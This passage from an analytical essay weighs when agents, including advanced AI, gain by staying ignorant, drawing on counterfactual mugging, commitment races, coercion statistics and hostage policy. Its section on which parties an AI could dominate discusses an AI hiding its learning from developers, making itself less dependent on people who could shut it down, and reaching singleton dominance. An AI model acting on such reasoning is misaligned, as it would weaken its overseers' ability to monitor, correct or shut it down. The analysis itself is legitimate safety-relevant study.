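The results in *Connecting the Dots* were unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the more complex patterns. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers compared, and both models are now old. It would be unwise to expect a highly capable AI to remain ignorant of a fact merely because the AI had never read it. For the same reason, people might not believe such an AI when it claimed not to know something.

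Suppose the agent in the thousand-question example could also infer each harmful answer from any one of several useful answers, with a separate set of useful answers for each harmful one. If each set has 5 answers, skipping them means giving up 5 to avoid a loss of 10. The agent skips 120 questions in all and gets 880. If each set has 15 answers, skipping them would mean giving up 15 to avoid a loss of 10, so the agent does better to learn everything and get 780.

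However the facts are connected, this agent will never give up more than 200 useful answers to avoid the harmful ones, because the harmful ones can lose it only 200 in total. Connections between facts can make an exception wider, but they also mean the agent must give up more useful answers to stay ignorant, and once that number passes 200 it should stop trying.

People face this choice when they plan a family and don't want to know whether they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease. Someone with an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying it. *Huntington's disease*, a clinical review, describes an exclusion test, which compares the DNA of an embryo or foetus with that of its grandparents. If the relevant chromosome came from the healthy grandparent, there is no risk. If it came from the affected grandparent, the risk is 50 percent, the same as the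 parent's own. The parent doesn't learn from either result whether they carry the gene.

With embryos created by in vitro fertilisation, a couple using this test would reject half on average. With a direct test, they would reject about half if the at-risk parent carried the gene and none otherwise, which averages to a quarter. Staying ignorant therefore means rejecting an extra quarter of the embryos on average. Some parents may think this loss worthwhile, and it affects only this decision.

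A clinic could instead run the direct test and keep the result to itself. *Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis of Neurodegenerative Diseases* points out that secrecy becomes difficult if no embryo is suitable for transfer, since the couple may guess why. The clinic may also have to go through with the procedure when the parent does not carry the gene, because stopping would reveal the result.

### A harm that could be anywhere

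A different change to the example has a much larger effect. The agent already skips the 20 harmful questions. It now learns that one of the other 980 answers would lose it 2,000, and it has no way to tell which. The average value of each is

(979 − 2,000) ÷ 980 ≈ −1.04.

Looking up all 980 answers would leave the agent with −1,021, and looking up any smaller number at random would also lose on average. Finding the dangerous answer would show that the rest were safe, but even counting that benefit, the first question is worth slightly less than zero. The agent's best policy is therefore to learn nothing, although 979 of the 980 answers would help it.

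For this to happen, the hidden loss must outweigh everything the agent could gain from the other answers. If there were 10,000 questions of this kind instead of 980, looking them all up would bring 9,999 − 2,000 = 7,999, and the agent should go ahead. An agent with more to learn is therefore harder to deter. The agent must also think it fairly likely that a dangerous answer exists. With 980 questions, it should look them all up unless it puts the chance that there is one above about 49 percent.

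Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study learning agents that cannot locate the dangers they face. These agents are certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could describe. To achieve this, an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless it can expect almost perfect rewards forever, it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to do anything that would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues regard the second outcome as a severe loss too, since even a pen gives a person some power to harm themselves.

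This danger comes from learning by acting. An agent can read about a poison without swallowing it, and it doesn't have to aim for perfect performance in every possible environment. The result gives it a strong reason to be careful with experiments, but also a reason to find out as much as possible before trying anything.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how an agent might learn while avoiding disaster. They multiply its chances of avoiding disaster at each step, so small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster throughout. They call the problem hopeless if the agent can learn only by trying things, because any untried act could be disastrous.

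They therefore let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They also assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk limited by how much the situations differ. Even then, an agent that doesn't keep asking can be almost certain to cause a disaster. But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) likewise asks for help in unfamiliar situations and gradually becomes self-sufficient.

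So an agent that can't locate a danger by itself may still have good reason to gather information, as long as someone else knows more than it does or the dangerous cases resemble one another. This helps the first superintelligence less, because it might have nobody more knowledgeable to ask.

How would an agent know that a danger existed without knowing anything about where it was? *Partial Awareness* (2018) shows that this kind of knowledge is possible. For example, someone may value a quantum computer more than an ordinary one without being able to define what makes it a quantum computer. But evidence of a danger usually gives some clue to its location. A warning that one of 980 answers is dangerous must have come from somewhere, and the agent could investigate the source.

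The AI might put off a question until it knew more. It could still look up the answer later, whereas an answer may be hard to forget once learned. The survey *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes one line of research in which people prefer more flexibility when they are unaware of more of the relevant possibilities. But most knowledge gives an agent new options, so a wish for flexibility is a better argument for caution about suspicious questions than for giving up learning altogether.

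### What a general restraint would need

These are the results for the different versions of the example:

| What the agent faces | Learn everything | Skip only the dangers it can identify | Learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful answers | 780 | 980 | 0 |
| 20 harmful answers, each of which it could infer from any of 5 useful ones | 780 | 880 | 0 |
| 20 harmful answers, each of which it could infer from any of 15 useful ones | 780 | 680 | 0 |
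| 20 harmful answers, and a loss of 2,000 that it can locate | −1,221 | 979 | 0 |
| 20 harmful answers, and a loss of 2,000 that it can't locate | −1,221 | −1,021 | 0 |

Learning nothing is the best choice only in the last row. A reason for ignorance would have to meet three conditions to hold back an agent's learning in general.

1. The harm is large. After allowing for how likely it is, it must outweigh everything the agent would gain by learning.
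2. The agent can't locate the harm in advance. Otherwise, it could avoid the dangerous fact and its neighbours and learn the rest, as in the fourth row.
3. The agent can't separate the harm from useful knowledge. It must have no way to let somebody else check the answers first, to learn unobserved if the harm comes from other people's reactions, or to keep the dangerous part away from whatever makes its decisions.

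The second condition has an exception, but it applies to few facts. If an agent could infer a dangerous fact from almost any useful knowledge, it would have to give up almost all useful knowledge, even if it knew exactly which fact to avoid.

A reason to avoid knowing how to make weapons would rule out more learning than most. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence without rivals might choose not to develop weapons of mass destruction if it saw a risk that it would later become unstable and break apart. Knowledge of how to make such weapons could do enormous harm, and would be hard to separate from useful knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* warns that even if developers remove all explicit instructions for making a pathogen from a model's training data, clues may remain in descriptions of standard laboratory methods. An agent that wanted to avoid learning how to make one might have to give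 up a good deal of biology. But it would know which subject to avoid, and could still learn about astronomy, law and most of engineering.

A commitment race, in which each party gains by committing itself before it learns what the others have committed to, is probably the best candidate for a general restraint. An agent might be able to infer a rival's commitment from many different facts about the rival, without knowing beforehand which ones would reveal it. Whether learning the commitment would be harmful enough to justify avoiding all those facts would depend on what the rival could do to the agent and how much the agent needed from the rival.

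## Does a dominant party need ignorance to resist threats?

An agent might avoid learning a rival's demand because the rival could hurt it for refusing, or because it needs something the rival could withhold. Neither reason matters much to a dominant party, one that others can do little to harm and that loses little by harming them or doing without them. Power therefore also gives an agent threat resistance, the ability to make threats against it unprofitable. The shopkeeper in the earlier example could get the same protection only by being out of the racketeer's reach.

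### What power changes

Suppose the racketeer picks a shop that belongs to a large company, and again threatens to wreck it unless he is paid 3. He could have done 8 worth of damage to the shopkeeper's premises, but the company's guards would stop him after he had done 2. The company would lose less by refusing than by paying 3, and he can't hope to get more than 2 from it.

The company can also hit back. If it refuses with probability r, and carrying out the threat would cost him C, his expected gain is

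3(1 − r) − Cr.

When C is 1, as before, the threat is worth making unless the chance of refusal is above 75 percent. If the company would hunt him down afterwards, raising C to 27, the threat is worth making only when the chance of refusal is below 10 percent. Unless he has bound himself to carry out the threat, the company also has good reason to doubt that he would. It therefore loses little by hearing what he wants.

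Power can also remove the merchant's reason for ignorance. If he could grow the farmer's crop himself, he could learn which port is safe, lose her trust and still earn 3.

Suppose an agent can keep open a channel through which others send it messages. The useful information that arrives is worth 10, but the channel also exposes the agent to a demand for 40, which it will have to meet with probability q. Keeping the channel open is therefore worth 10 − 40q. If the agent publicly closes the channel, nobody makes the demand, and the agent gets 0.

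| Size of the demand | Chance of having to meet it | Expected loss | Value of the open channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | −10 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 8 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 200 | −190 |

An agent in the first row should close the channel, while the more powerful agent in the second row should keep it open. In the last row, the agent faces a party that may be weak in every other way but can extract 400 with probability 0.5, so the agent should close the channel.

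The agent should keep the channel open when q is below the value of the information divided by the size of the demand. That threshold is 25 percent for a demand of 40 and 2.5 percent for a demand of 400. A powerful agent usually has more to lose. If growing ten times richer means facing demands ten times as large, the agent is safer only if q falls more than tenfold or the information also becomes more valuable. To decide whether an agent should listen, we therefore need to know what a particular party could make it give up and how likely that is, not just how wealthy or intelligent the agent is.

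### Strength as a handicap

Schelling warned against assuming that the stronger side has the advantage in bargaining. He wrote that intelligence, wealth, and physical or military strength "often have a contrary value." In his example, a man at the door says he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10, and he is more convincing if his eyes are bloodshot. Being far stronger would hardly help the householder, because someone ready to stab himself has little fear of retaliation. The threat works because the householder doesn't want the man to get hurt.

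Dominance therefore depends on what an agent cares about as well as what it can do. An AI that cared only about paperclips could ignore the man on the porch, but one that cared about human lives could be threatened by anyone able to endanger a person.

Schelling also points out that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary who isn't intelligent enough to understand it. Failing to understand a threat protects its target in much the same way as failing to receive it. A highly capable AI could hardly use this defence, because few people would believe that it hadn't understood the threat.

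However, size can help a party refuse demands. Schelling compares a union that negotiates with many employers to a company that negotiates only with that union. The union can credibly say that conceding to one employer would weaken its position with the others, while the company has no other negotiations to point to. A great power that faces many small challengers is in the union's position.

Strong states nevertheless have a poor record when they make threats themselves. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), the political scientist Todd Sechser tried to explain why. His data, published the following year in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, cover 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it didn't. Sechser counts a threat as successful only if the target complied in full.

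| Challenger | Number of threats | Successful threats |
|---|---|---|
| All challengers | 210 | 87 (41%) |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 59 (36%) |
| Spent less on its military than the target | 47 | 28 (60%) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 6 (18%) |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (46%) |

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that when a state gives in to one demand, it may invite others. A challenger could allow for this by asking for less or by offering something in return. But military strength makes it harder for a challenger to judge how much the target fears for its reputation, so strong challengers tend to offer too little.

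A strong challenger may also have trouble making a believable promise to stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* explains that for a threat to work, the target has to believe that it will be punished if it resists and that it won't be if it complies. Greater power makes the threat easier to believe but the promise not to punish a target that complies harder to believe.

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser argues that strong states take more risks because they fear war less. In his model, a challenger makes one demand, which the target accepts or rejects. If the target rejects it, the two fight a war in which both suffer losses and the winner takes everything.

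Suppose the challenger and the target are arguing over territory worth 100 to each. War would do the target either 10 or 30 in damage, whoever wins. The two amounts are equally likely, and the challenger doesn't know which is right. A strong challenger would win 60 percent of the time and suffer only 4 in damage. A target that would suffer 10 can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from war, so it will give up at most 70 to avoid one. A target that would suffer 30 can expect only 10, so it will give up to 90.

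If the strong challenger demands 70, it is certain to get it. If it demands 90, it gets 90 half the time and has to fight the other half, which is worth 60 − 4 = 56. The average is 73, so it demands 90. A weak challenger would win only 30 percent of the time and lose 20 by fighting. It demands 40, which it is certain to get, because demanding 60 would average only 35.

| | Weak challenger | Strong challenger |
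|---|---|---|
| Best demand | 40 | 90 |
| How often the target accepts | Always | Half the time |
| Average result for the challenger | 40 | 73 |

The strong challenger's threats fail half the time, yet it does much better than the weak one. It would do even better, averaging 80, if it could find out beforehand how much war would harm the target. Its threats fail because it knows too little about the target, so it has a reason to gather more information.

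Sechser's main historical example fits this explanation. In 1939, Stalin demanded territory and bases from Finland to protect Leningrad. His negotiators spent months trying to find out how firmly the Finns would resist. At one point they indicated an island on a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns might give it up. The Finns saw what the Soviets were doing and refused to cooperate. Stalin barely reduced his demands, and when Finland still refused them, he invaded.

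A target can thus gain by hiding what it knows about itself, even when it is much weaker. A strong party therefore has reason to expect others to keep secrets, but no reason to avoid learning them.

### Giving in to a weaker party

When a strong party's threat fails, the party can usually still walk away or use force. Finland refused Stalin's demands for territory and, after more than three months of fighting, gave up more than he had demanded, though the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. In 1990, Iraq ignored an American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies drove its army out the following year. Such failures can harm the strong party badly, as Sechser also argues about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*. But they don't show that the strong party would have been better off unable to hear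 threats from the weak.

To find out how often strong states give in, we have to look at threats by minor powers against major ones. Sechser's 210 threats involve 242 pairs of challenger and target, because some threats came from several states at once. A minor power threatened a major one in only 16 of these pairs, or 6.6 percent, while a major power threatened a minor one in 114.

This is less reassuring for strong states than it sounds. Only eight states counted as major powers during the period, but three of them, Britain, the Soviet Union and France, were among the four states that received the most threats, including threats from other major powers.

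Challengers that spent less on their militaries than their targets got everything they demanded in 28 of 47 cases. But a weak state probably doesn't threaten a stronger one unless it has some special reason to expect success, so we can't infer that a typical weak state would succeed that often. Some of these challengers may also have been only slightly weaker, or stronger in the place that mattered. Sechser treats such simple comparisons as a starting point for more careful analysis.

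In the open-channel example, q is the chance that someone makes the demand multiplied by the chance that the agent then has to meet it. If a weaker party made its demand only 5 percent of the time, and the agent had to meet it in 60 percent of those cases, q would be 0.03. The expected loss from a demand for 40 would be 1.2, and the agent should keep the channel open. Weak parties may therefore succeed with most of the demands they make without giving the strong much reason to stop listening.

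### Hostages

A hostage-taker is a better example of the weak party in the last row of the table. A small armed group couldn't defeat the United States, but it can threaten one thing the government values very highly.

The American policy of refusing concessions to such groups dates from 1973, when members of Black September, a Palestinian group, seized diplomats in Khartoum. The US president, asked about their demands, said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), the captors heard news of his remarks and murdered two Americans and a Belgian hours later. His refusal came too late to deter the threat because they had already taken the hostages.

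Supporters of refusing to pay ransom hope that it will discourage later kidnappings. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses a database of at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage abroad between 2001 and 2016. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States and Britain, which refuse to pay, had 225 and 137 citizens taken, and France, which often paid, had 143. These are raw counts, so they also depend on how many citizens of each country were within the kidnappers' reach.

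Refusing to pay ransom does seem to be bad for hostages. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 percent of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. New America attributes part of the American result to the United States' prominent role in the world, which may make its citizens targets for murder as well as ransom.

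Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reach a different conclusion about later kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often the countries made concessions, then studied how kidnappings changed over time. They estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the estimate is 26 to 57 percent.

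These findings conflict less than they appear to. New America compares countries with different policies, while Brandt and colleagues study what happens after kidnappers win concessions. A concession could encourage kidnapping even if a stated policy of refusal did little to prevent it, because kidnappers may not know about the policy or may not believe it.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives both of these reasons for the policy's apparent weakness. The US government also undermined it by secretly selling arms to Iran in return for help freeing hostages in Lebanon. Some kidnappers can gain even if nobody pays, since they may want publicity or a shield against attack. In his view, what happens to the kidnappers seems to affect further kidnappings most. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch and punish kidnappers and destroy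 their organisations.

If he is right, a strong state's ability to retaliate protects it more than its refusal to pay does. To retaliate, it has to know who the kidnappers are and where to find them. New America notes that negotiating with kidnappers gives governments a chance to learn this. Hearing a demand can therefore make a strong party safer, while knowing who is behind a threat is much less useful to a party that can't retaliate.

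A government that refuses concessions to kidnappers still listens to them, but it tries to commit itself not to pay, whatever it hears. If it refused all contact, it would lose the chance to trace the kidnappers, and a group that mainly wanted publicity would still have a reason to take hostages.

### Which parties an AI could dominate

Today's AI systems are the weaker party in their dealings with developers. A developer can switch a system off, retrain it, restrict what it can access and read much of what it writes. If a system expected its developer to react badly to seeing it learn something, it could have a reason to avoid being seen learning it.

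But ignorance would give such a system little protection from threats. A threat works by getting its target to choose something. A developer who can rewrite a system's goals doesn't need the system to choose anything, so they have no need to make a demand that the system could refuse to hear.

A much more capable AI might still be far from dominant. If it ran in data centres that people owned, powered and could shut down, they could destroy nearly everything it was trying to achieve. Although less intelligent than the AI, they could extract the equivalent of 400. Blocking their messages would be a poor defence, since they could shut it down without sending one. It would have more reason to find out what they were planning and make itself less dependent on them, or to win their trust.

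A dominant AI could have a reason to remain visibly ignorant if it wanted people's trust. For example, people might agree to give an AI more resources if they could verify that it had never learned how to disable their security systems. An AI that could take the resources anyway would have no such reason, unless it cared about having people's consent. An AI's power could also make its promises of restraint harder to believe, if people react to a powerful AI as targets react to a powerful state. It might then have to give up more to be trusted, but only as long as it needed or wanted their trust.

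Bostrom's extreme case is what he calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent that has no significant rivals or opposition and can by itself determine what happens in the world. Nobody could credibly threaten such an agent or withhold much that it needed. Its strategic reasons for ignorance would almost disappear, leaving only reasons that don't depend on other parties, such as a final goal of not knowing something.

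An AI's strategic reasons for ignorance therefore weaken as people lose the power to harm it or refuse it help. If people relied on those reasons to limit what it learned, the limits would fail when people had the fewest other ways to control it.

### Rivals of similar power

An AI that dominated humans might still have to deal with other AIs. Bostrom's caveat about strategic complications applies to any superintelligent agent that can't rule out a powerful rival, and an agent might never be able to rule one out completely. Bostrom adds that such an agent might see a significant chance that it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence.

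Even a small chance of a powerful rival can matter if the rival could demand a great deal. If the agent in the open-channel example sees a 1 percent chance of having to meet a demand for 4,000, its expected loss is 40. That is more than the 10 it gains from the channel, so it should close the channel.

This assumes that the agent knows which channel the demand would use. If the demand could arrive through any of 100 such channels, the agent would have to close them all, giving up 1,000 to avoid an expected loss of 40. The rival would also have to notice the closed channels and drop its demand as a result. The agent has little reason to count on this, since the rival may not exist.

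Whether a rival exists, and how strong it is, would therefore be among the most useful things the agent could learn. Learning this is different from hearing the rival's demand, although the agent might come across both in the same place.

Knowing a rival's strength can itself cause problems. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* studies a model in which several actors compete to be first with a powerful new technology. Each can improve its chances by taking fewer safety precautions, but this raises the risk of a disaster that would harm them all. The paper compares cases in which the actors' capabilities are unknown, private or public.

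Rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but may cut more corners to get ahead if they are close. In an example with invented numbers, two actors are equally likely to be close or far apart, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent if they don't know which. Learning that they are far apart lowers the risk to 2 percent. If learning that they are close raised it to 14 percent, the average risk would be 8 percent, and they would be safer knowing. At 30 percent, the average would be 16 percent, and they would be safer not knowing.

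In the model, the result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves an actor's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested, based on an earlier model published in 2016, that public information is more dangerous than private information. In the newer model, this holds only when the race is highly decisive. When it is less decisive, public knowledge of capabilities makes the actors better off.

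The danger in the model comes from learning that a rival is close, which supports the view that ignorance matters more between equals than when one party is far ahead. But the model compares the risks to everyone under different information conditions, and doesn't let the actors choose what to learn. Two AIs of similar power might both be safer if neither knew the other's strength, yet each could still gain by secretly finding out. To stay ignorant, they would need to agree not to look and have some way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

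## Can committing in advance replace staying ignorant?

Two rivals that agree not to investigate each other's strength must each check that the other is keeping the agreement. They could instead precommit before investigating freely, which means binding themselves to a course of action whatever they later learn.

If the merchant in the earlier example could bind himself to sell honestly, and the farmer could see that he had, she would trust him with the crop. He would then earn 2 whether or not he knew which port was safe.

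### A coin the agent would rather not see

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is always honest and can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

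0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

while being the kind that refuses is worth nothing. An agent would therefore gladly sign a binding promise to pay. But if it hasn't signed one and sees that the coin has landed tails, an ordinary expected utility maximiser refuses, because paying can no longer get it anything. Omega foresees this, so the agent gets nothing on heads either.

Now suppose that Omega asks, "Will you pay if it's tails?" before showing the agent the coin. The same agent says yes, so it would give up almost $4,950 to avoid seeing the coin before it answers.

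| Agent | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sees the coin first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, answers without seeing the coin | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Updateless, sees the coin first | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |

The theorem on free information doesn't apply because Omega's gift depends on what the agent would do once informed. Omega doesn't have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability a, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 50.5 percent.

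The agent in the last row comes from a post that Wei Dai published a few months later, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats an agent as a program whose input is everything it remembers and observes, and whose output is an act. The program considers what would happen if it answered a given input with a given act everywhere that something runs or imitates it. To make its prediction, Omega has to work out how the program responds to "tails", even when the coin has landed heads. Answering "pay" therefore loses 100 if the coin lands tails and gains 10,000 if it lands heads. The program counts both cases, since it doesn't discard a possibility just because its observations contradict it.

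An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even where the information favours another act. It can still use what it learns. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn holding five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. The best policy is to give the share of red among the remaining balls, so the agent starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 after drawing a red ball. The updateless agent uses every draw, as an ordinary agent would, because a policy of doing so looked best from the start.

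*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but doesn't involve Omega. Alice has a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she can show it to Bob, who is good at working out how she thinks. She loses nothing if he is sure the card is low, $1 if he is sure it is high, and 25 cents if he can't tell. When the card is low, she is tempted to show it, but if she always does, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose 50 cents on average. She would do better if Bob knew she hadn't looked at the card. An updateless Alice can look at the card and keep it hidden even when it is low, so she loses only 25 cents.

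### Hearing a threat without giving in

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If an ordinary agent sees the other driver throw his steering wheel out of the window, the agent swerves and gets −1. A driver who knows this has good reason to throw his wheel. The agent could protect itself by visibly closing its eyes, much as the shopkeeper did by being out of town. But it could also adopt a policy of going straight whatever the other driver does, as long as he knows about the policy. He then does best to keep his wheel and swerve, so the agent can safely watch him.

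The agent can also discourage him with a milder policy. Suppose it will swerve if he does, but if he goes straight, it will go straight too with a probability of 10 percent. Throwing out his wheel now gets him

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

on average, compared with 0 if he swerves.

The shopkeeper could use the same kind of policy against the racketeer. If he knows that she will refuse to pay, whatever she hears, he has nothing to gain by threatening her and would lose 1 by wrecking the shop. She can then leave her telephone connected, listen to his demand and perhaps find out who he is. But if he commits himself to the threat without knowing her policy, she loses 8 by sticking to it, whereas she would have lost only 3 by paying.

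### When seeing less and committing are equivalent

In some situations, commitment does exactly what partial ignorance does. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of an executive deciding whether to close a branch of her firm. The branch is viable with probability two thirds, and her payoff is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise. The branch manager knows whether it is viable. He would prefer to buy new equipment only if it is, but he cares more about keeping the branch open.

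If the executive can see whether he invests, he makes the same choice whether or not the branch is failing, because a different choice would reveal that the branch is failing. She therefore learns nothing from his choice, keeps the branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

The executive does better with a less direct view, in which an intermediary watches the manager and reports to her. If he invests, the intermediary always reports "fine". If he doesn't, the intermediary reports "fine" half the time and "bad" the other half. The manager of a failing branch is now willing not to invest, because the branch has an even chance of surviving. She closes a branch only if she hears "bad". She is right about every viable branch and half of the failing ones, so her average rises to 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

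She could get the same 5/6 while watching the manager herself, if she could bind herself to closing the branch only half the time when he doesn't invest. Whitmeyer proves more generally that a receiver who can choose how clearly to see the sender's message does as well as she would by committing to a response, provided she has two acts to choose from and cares about the message only for what it tells her.

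Commitment also protects the executive if she learns something before the manager decides whether to invest. She might, for example, commission a public report on the branch. Without commitment, the report can leave her worse off, but Whitmeyer proves that it never lowers her average result if she can commit to how she will respond. With commitment, a graph of her best result against her starting probabilities is convex, like Ramsey's graph for the oil company.

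A receiver who can only choose how clearly to see is also protected from being made worse off by a free public report when she has two actions to choose from, but not always when she has three. In Whitmeyer's counterexample, the report lowers her average payoff from about 1.288 to 1.279. If she could commit in advance, she would get about 1.385 with or without the report.

The executive only has to commit before the manager acts, so she can read the report and learn as much as she likes about the branch first. But only she can commit, and the result depends on the manager knowing the rule she has bound herself to.

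### Others have to know the policy

A commitment deters others only if they can see it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies cases in which others can see only part of a policy. An attacker may watch an airport for weeks and learn how often guards patrol the entrance, but not what the guards do out of sight. The airport can build a reputation for the visible patrols, but the attacker will assume that everything else is whatever suits the airport best at the time.

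In Conitzer's first example, the defender has four possible acts and gets 2 if the attacker can't tell any of them apart. If the attacker can tell them all apart, the defender can commit fully and gets 6.5. If the attacker can tell only which of two pairs an act belongs to, the defender gets 3.5. A party whose policy others can only partly verify may therefore get only part of the benefit of commitment, and ignorance may still be useful for getting the rest.

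Being predictable can take the place of making a visible promise. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses a close relative of the updateless agent. When this agent faces an accurate predictor, it treats its way of deciding as no less visible than a public commitment. It then acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. This works better the more accurately the other side can predict.

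Two AIs might show each other their programs, and each could then commit to cooperating if the other had made the same commitment. This can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that the two AIs' commitments may be incompatible.

The farmer might find it easier to check that the merchant has no contact with customs than to check the merchant's resolve. With a capable AI, resolve may be easier to check than ignorance. Its ignorance is hard to establish because it may infer what nobody has told it. Its policy may be easier to study than a person's because others can run copies of it through thousands of invented situations, but those tests would be informative only if it behaved the same way in real ones.

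### Commitment races

When both sides can commit, each wants the other to be the one reacting. Kokotajlo (2019) described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post about AI systems that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats unless it worries enough about its reputation. So if two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

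Coming first in such a race depends much more on how much each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits than on which one commits earlier. An agent can learn about the other without observing anything, because it might work out what the other has probably done just by thinking about it. Even thinking about bargaining in general might be enough. An agent that fears this has a reason to delay thinking as well as observing.

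If both agents commit in ignorance, their commitments may clash, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think for a little while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different mathematical definitions of a fair split, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

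An obvious objection is that an intelligent AI would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that agents would collectively do better to learn more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. Even an intelligent AI may therefore still be rather foolish when it commits. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big.

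DiGiovanni (2026) gives a simple case in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something they both want. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before finding out that the demands are incompatible.

We can work out when this would be tempting. Suppose there is 100 to share. If neither AI commits, each gets 50. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both commit, they fight and each loses L. An AI that puts the probability of its rival committing at y can expect

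- 60(1 − y) − Ly if it commits, and
- 50(1 − y) + 40y if it waits.

Committing is better only if y is below 10 ÷ (50 + L). This threshold is 20 percent if a clash would leave both sides with nothing (L = 0), and 5 percent if each would lose 150 (L = 150). The prospect of a terrible clash therefore gives rational agents a strong reason to wait rather than race, unless they are confident that the other side will wait. But an agent that stops thinking about its rival, for fear of what it might discover, has to rely on whatever estimate of y it started with.

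### Yudkowsky and Soto on the need for ignorance

The researcher Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updateless reasoning doesn't remove the trade-off between using information and being manipulated through it. An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns can respond well to its circumstances, but others can steer it by controlling what it learns. Ignoring that information makes the agent hard to steer but may lead it to respond badly. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who always adapts to the other avoids every crash, but an opponent can make him swerve by committing to drive straight. If he always drove straight himself, he would win against opponents who swerve and crash into those who don't.

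Soto thinks an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which parts to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could still exploit it.

An updateless agent responds to news in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that such an agent should never need to remain ignorant unless somebody punished it specifically for having learned something, and he thought anyone who did that would end up worse off.

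Soto agreed that an updateless agent can go on learning, but he worried about how it would choose which acts should depend on which information. The agent has to choose early, using its prior (the probabilities it starts with), and that prior may be bad. He knew of no rule that would suit every prior. Agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash, and he doubted that greater intelligence would solve this, since it makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at the board game Go but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

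The two therefore disagree less about ignorance than about how well updateless agents would cooperate. Yudkowsky's view is persuasive for an agent that already has a sound policy that others can see, but his claim about punishment is weaker when they can't see it. For example, if the farmer can't tell whether an informed merchant would stay honest, she gains by refusing to deal with him.

### Committing without closing one's mind

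An updateless agent must consider the relevant possibilities before it chooses its policy. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory only makes sense if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation. A proposal called open-minded updatelessness is meant for agents without that foresight.

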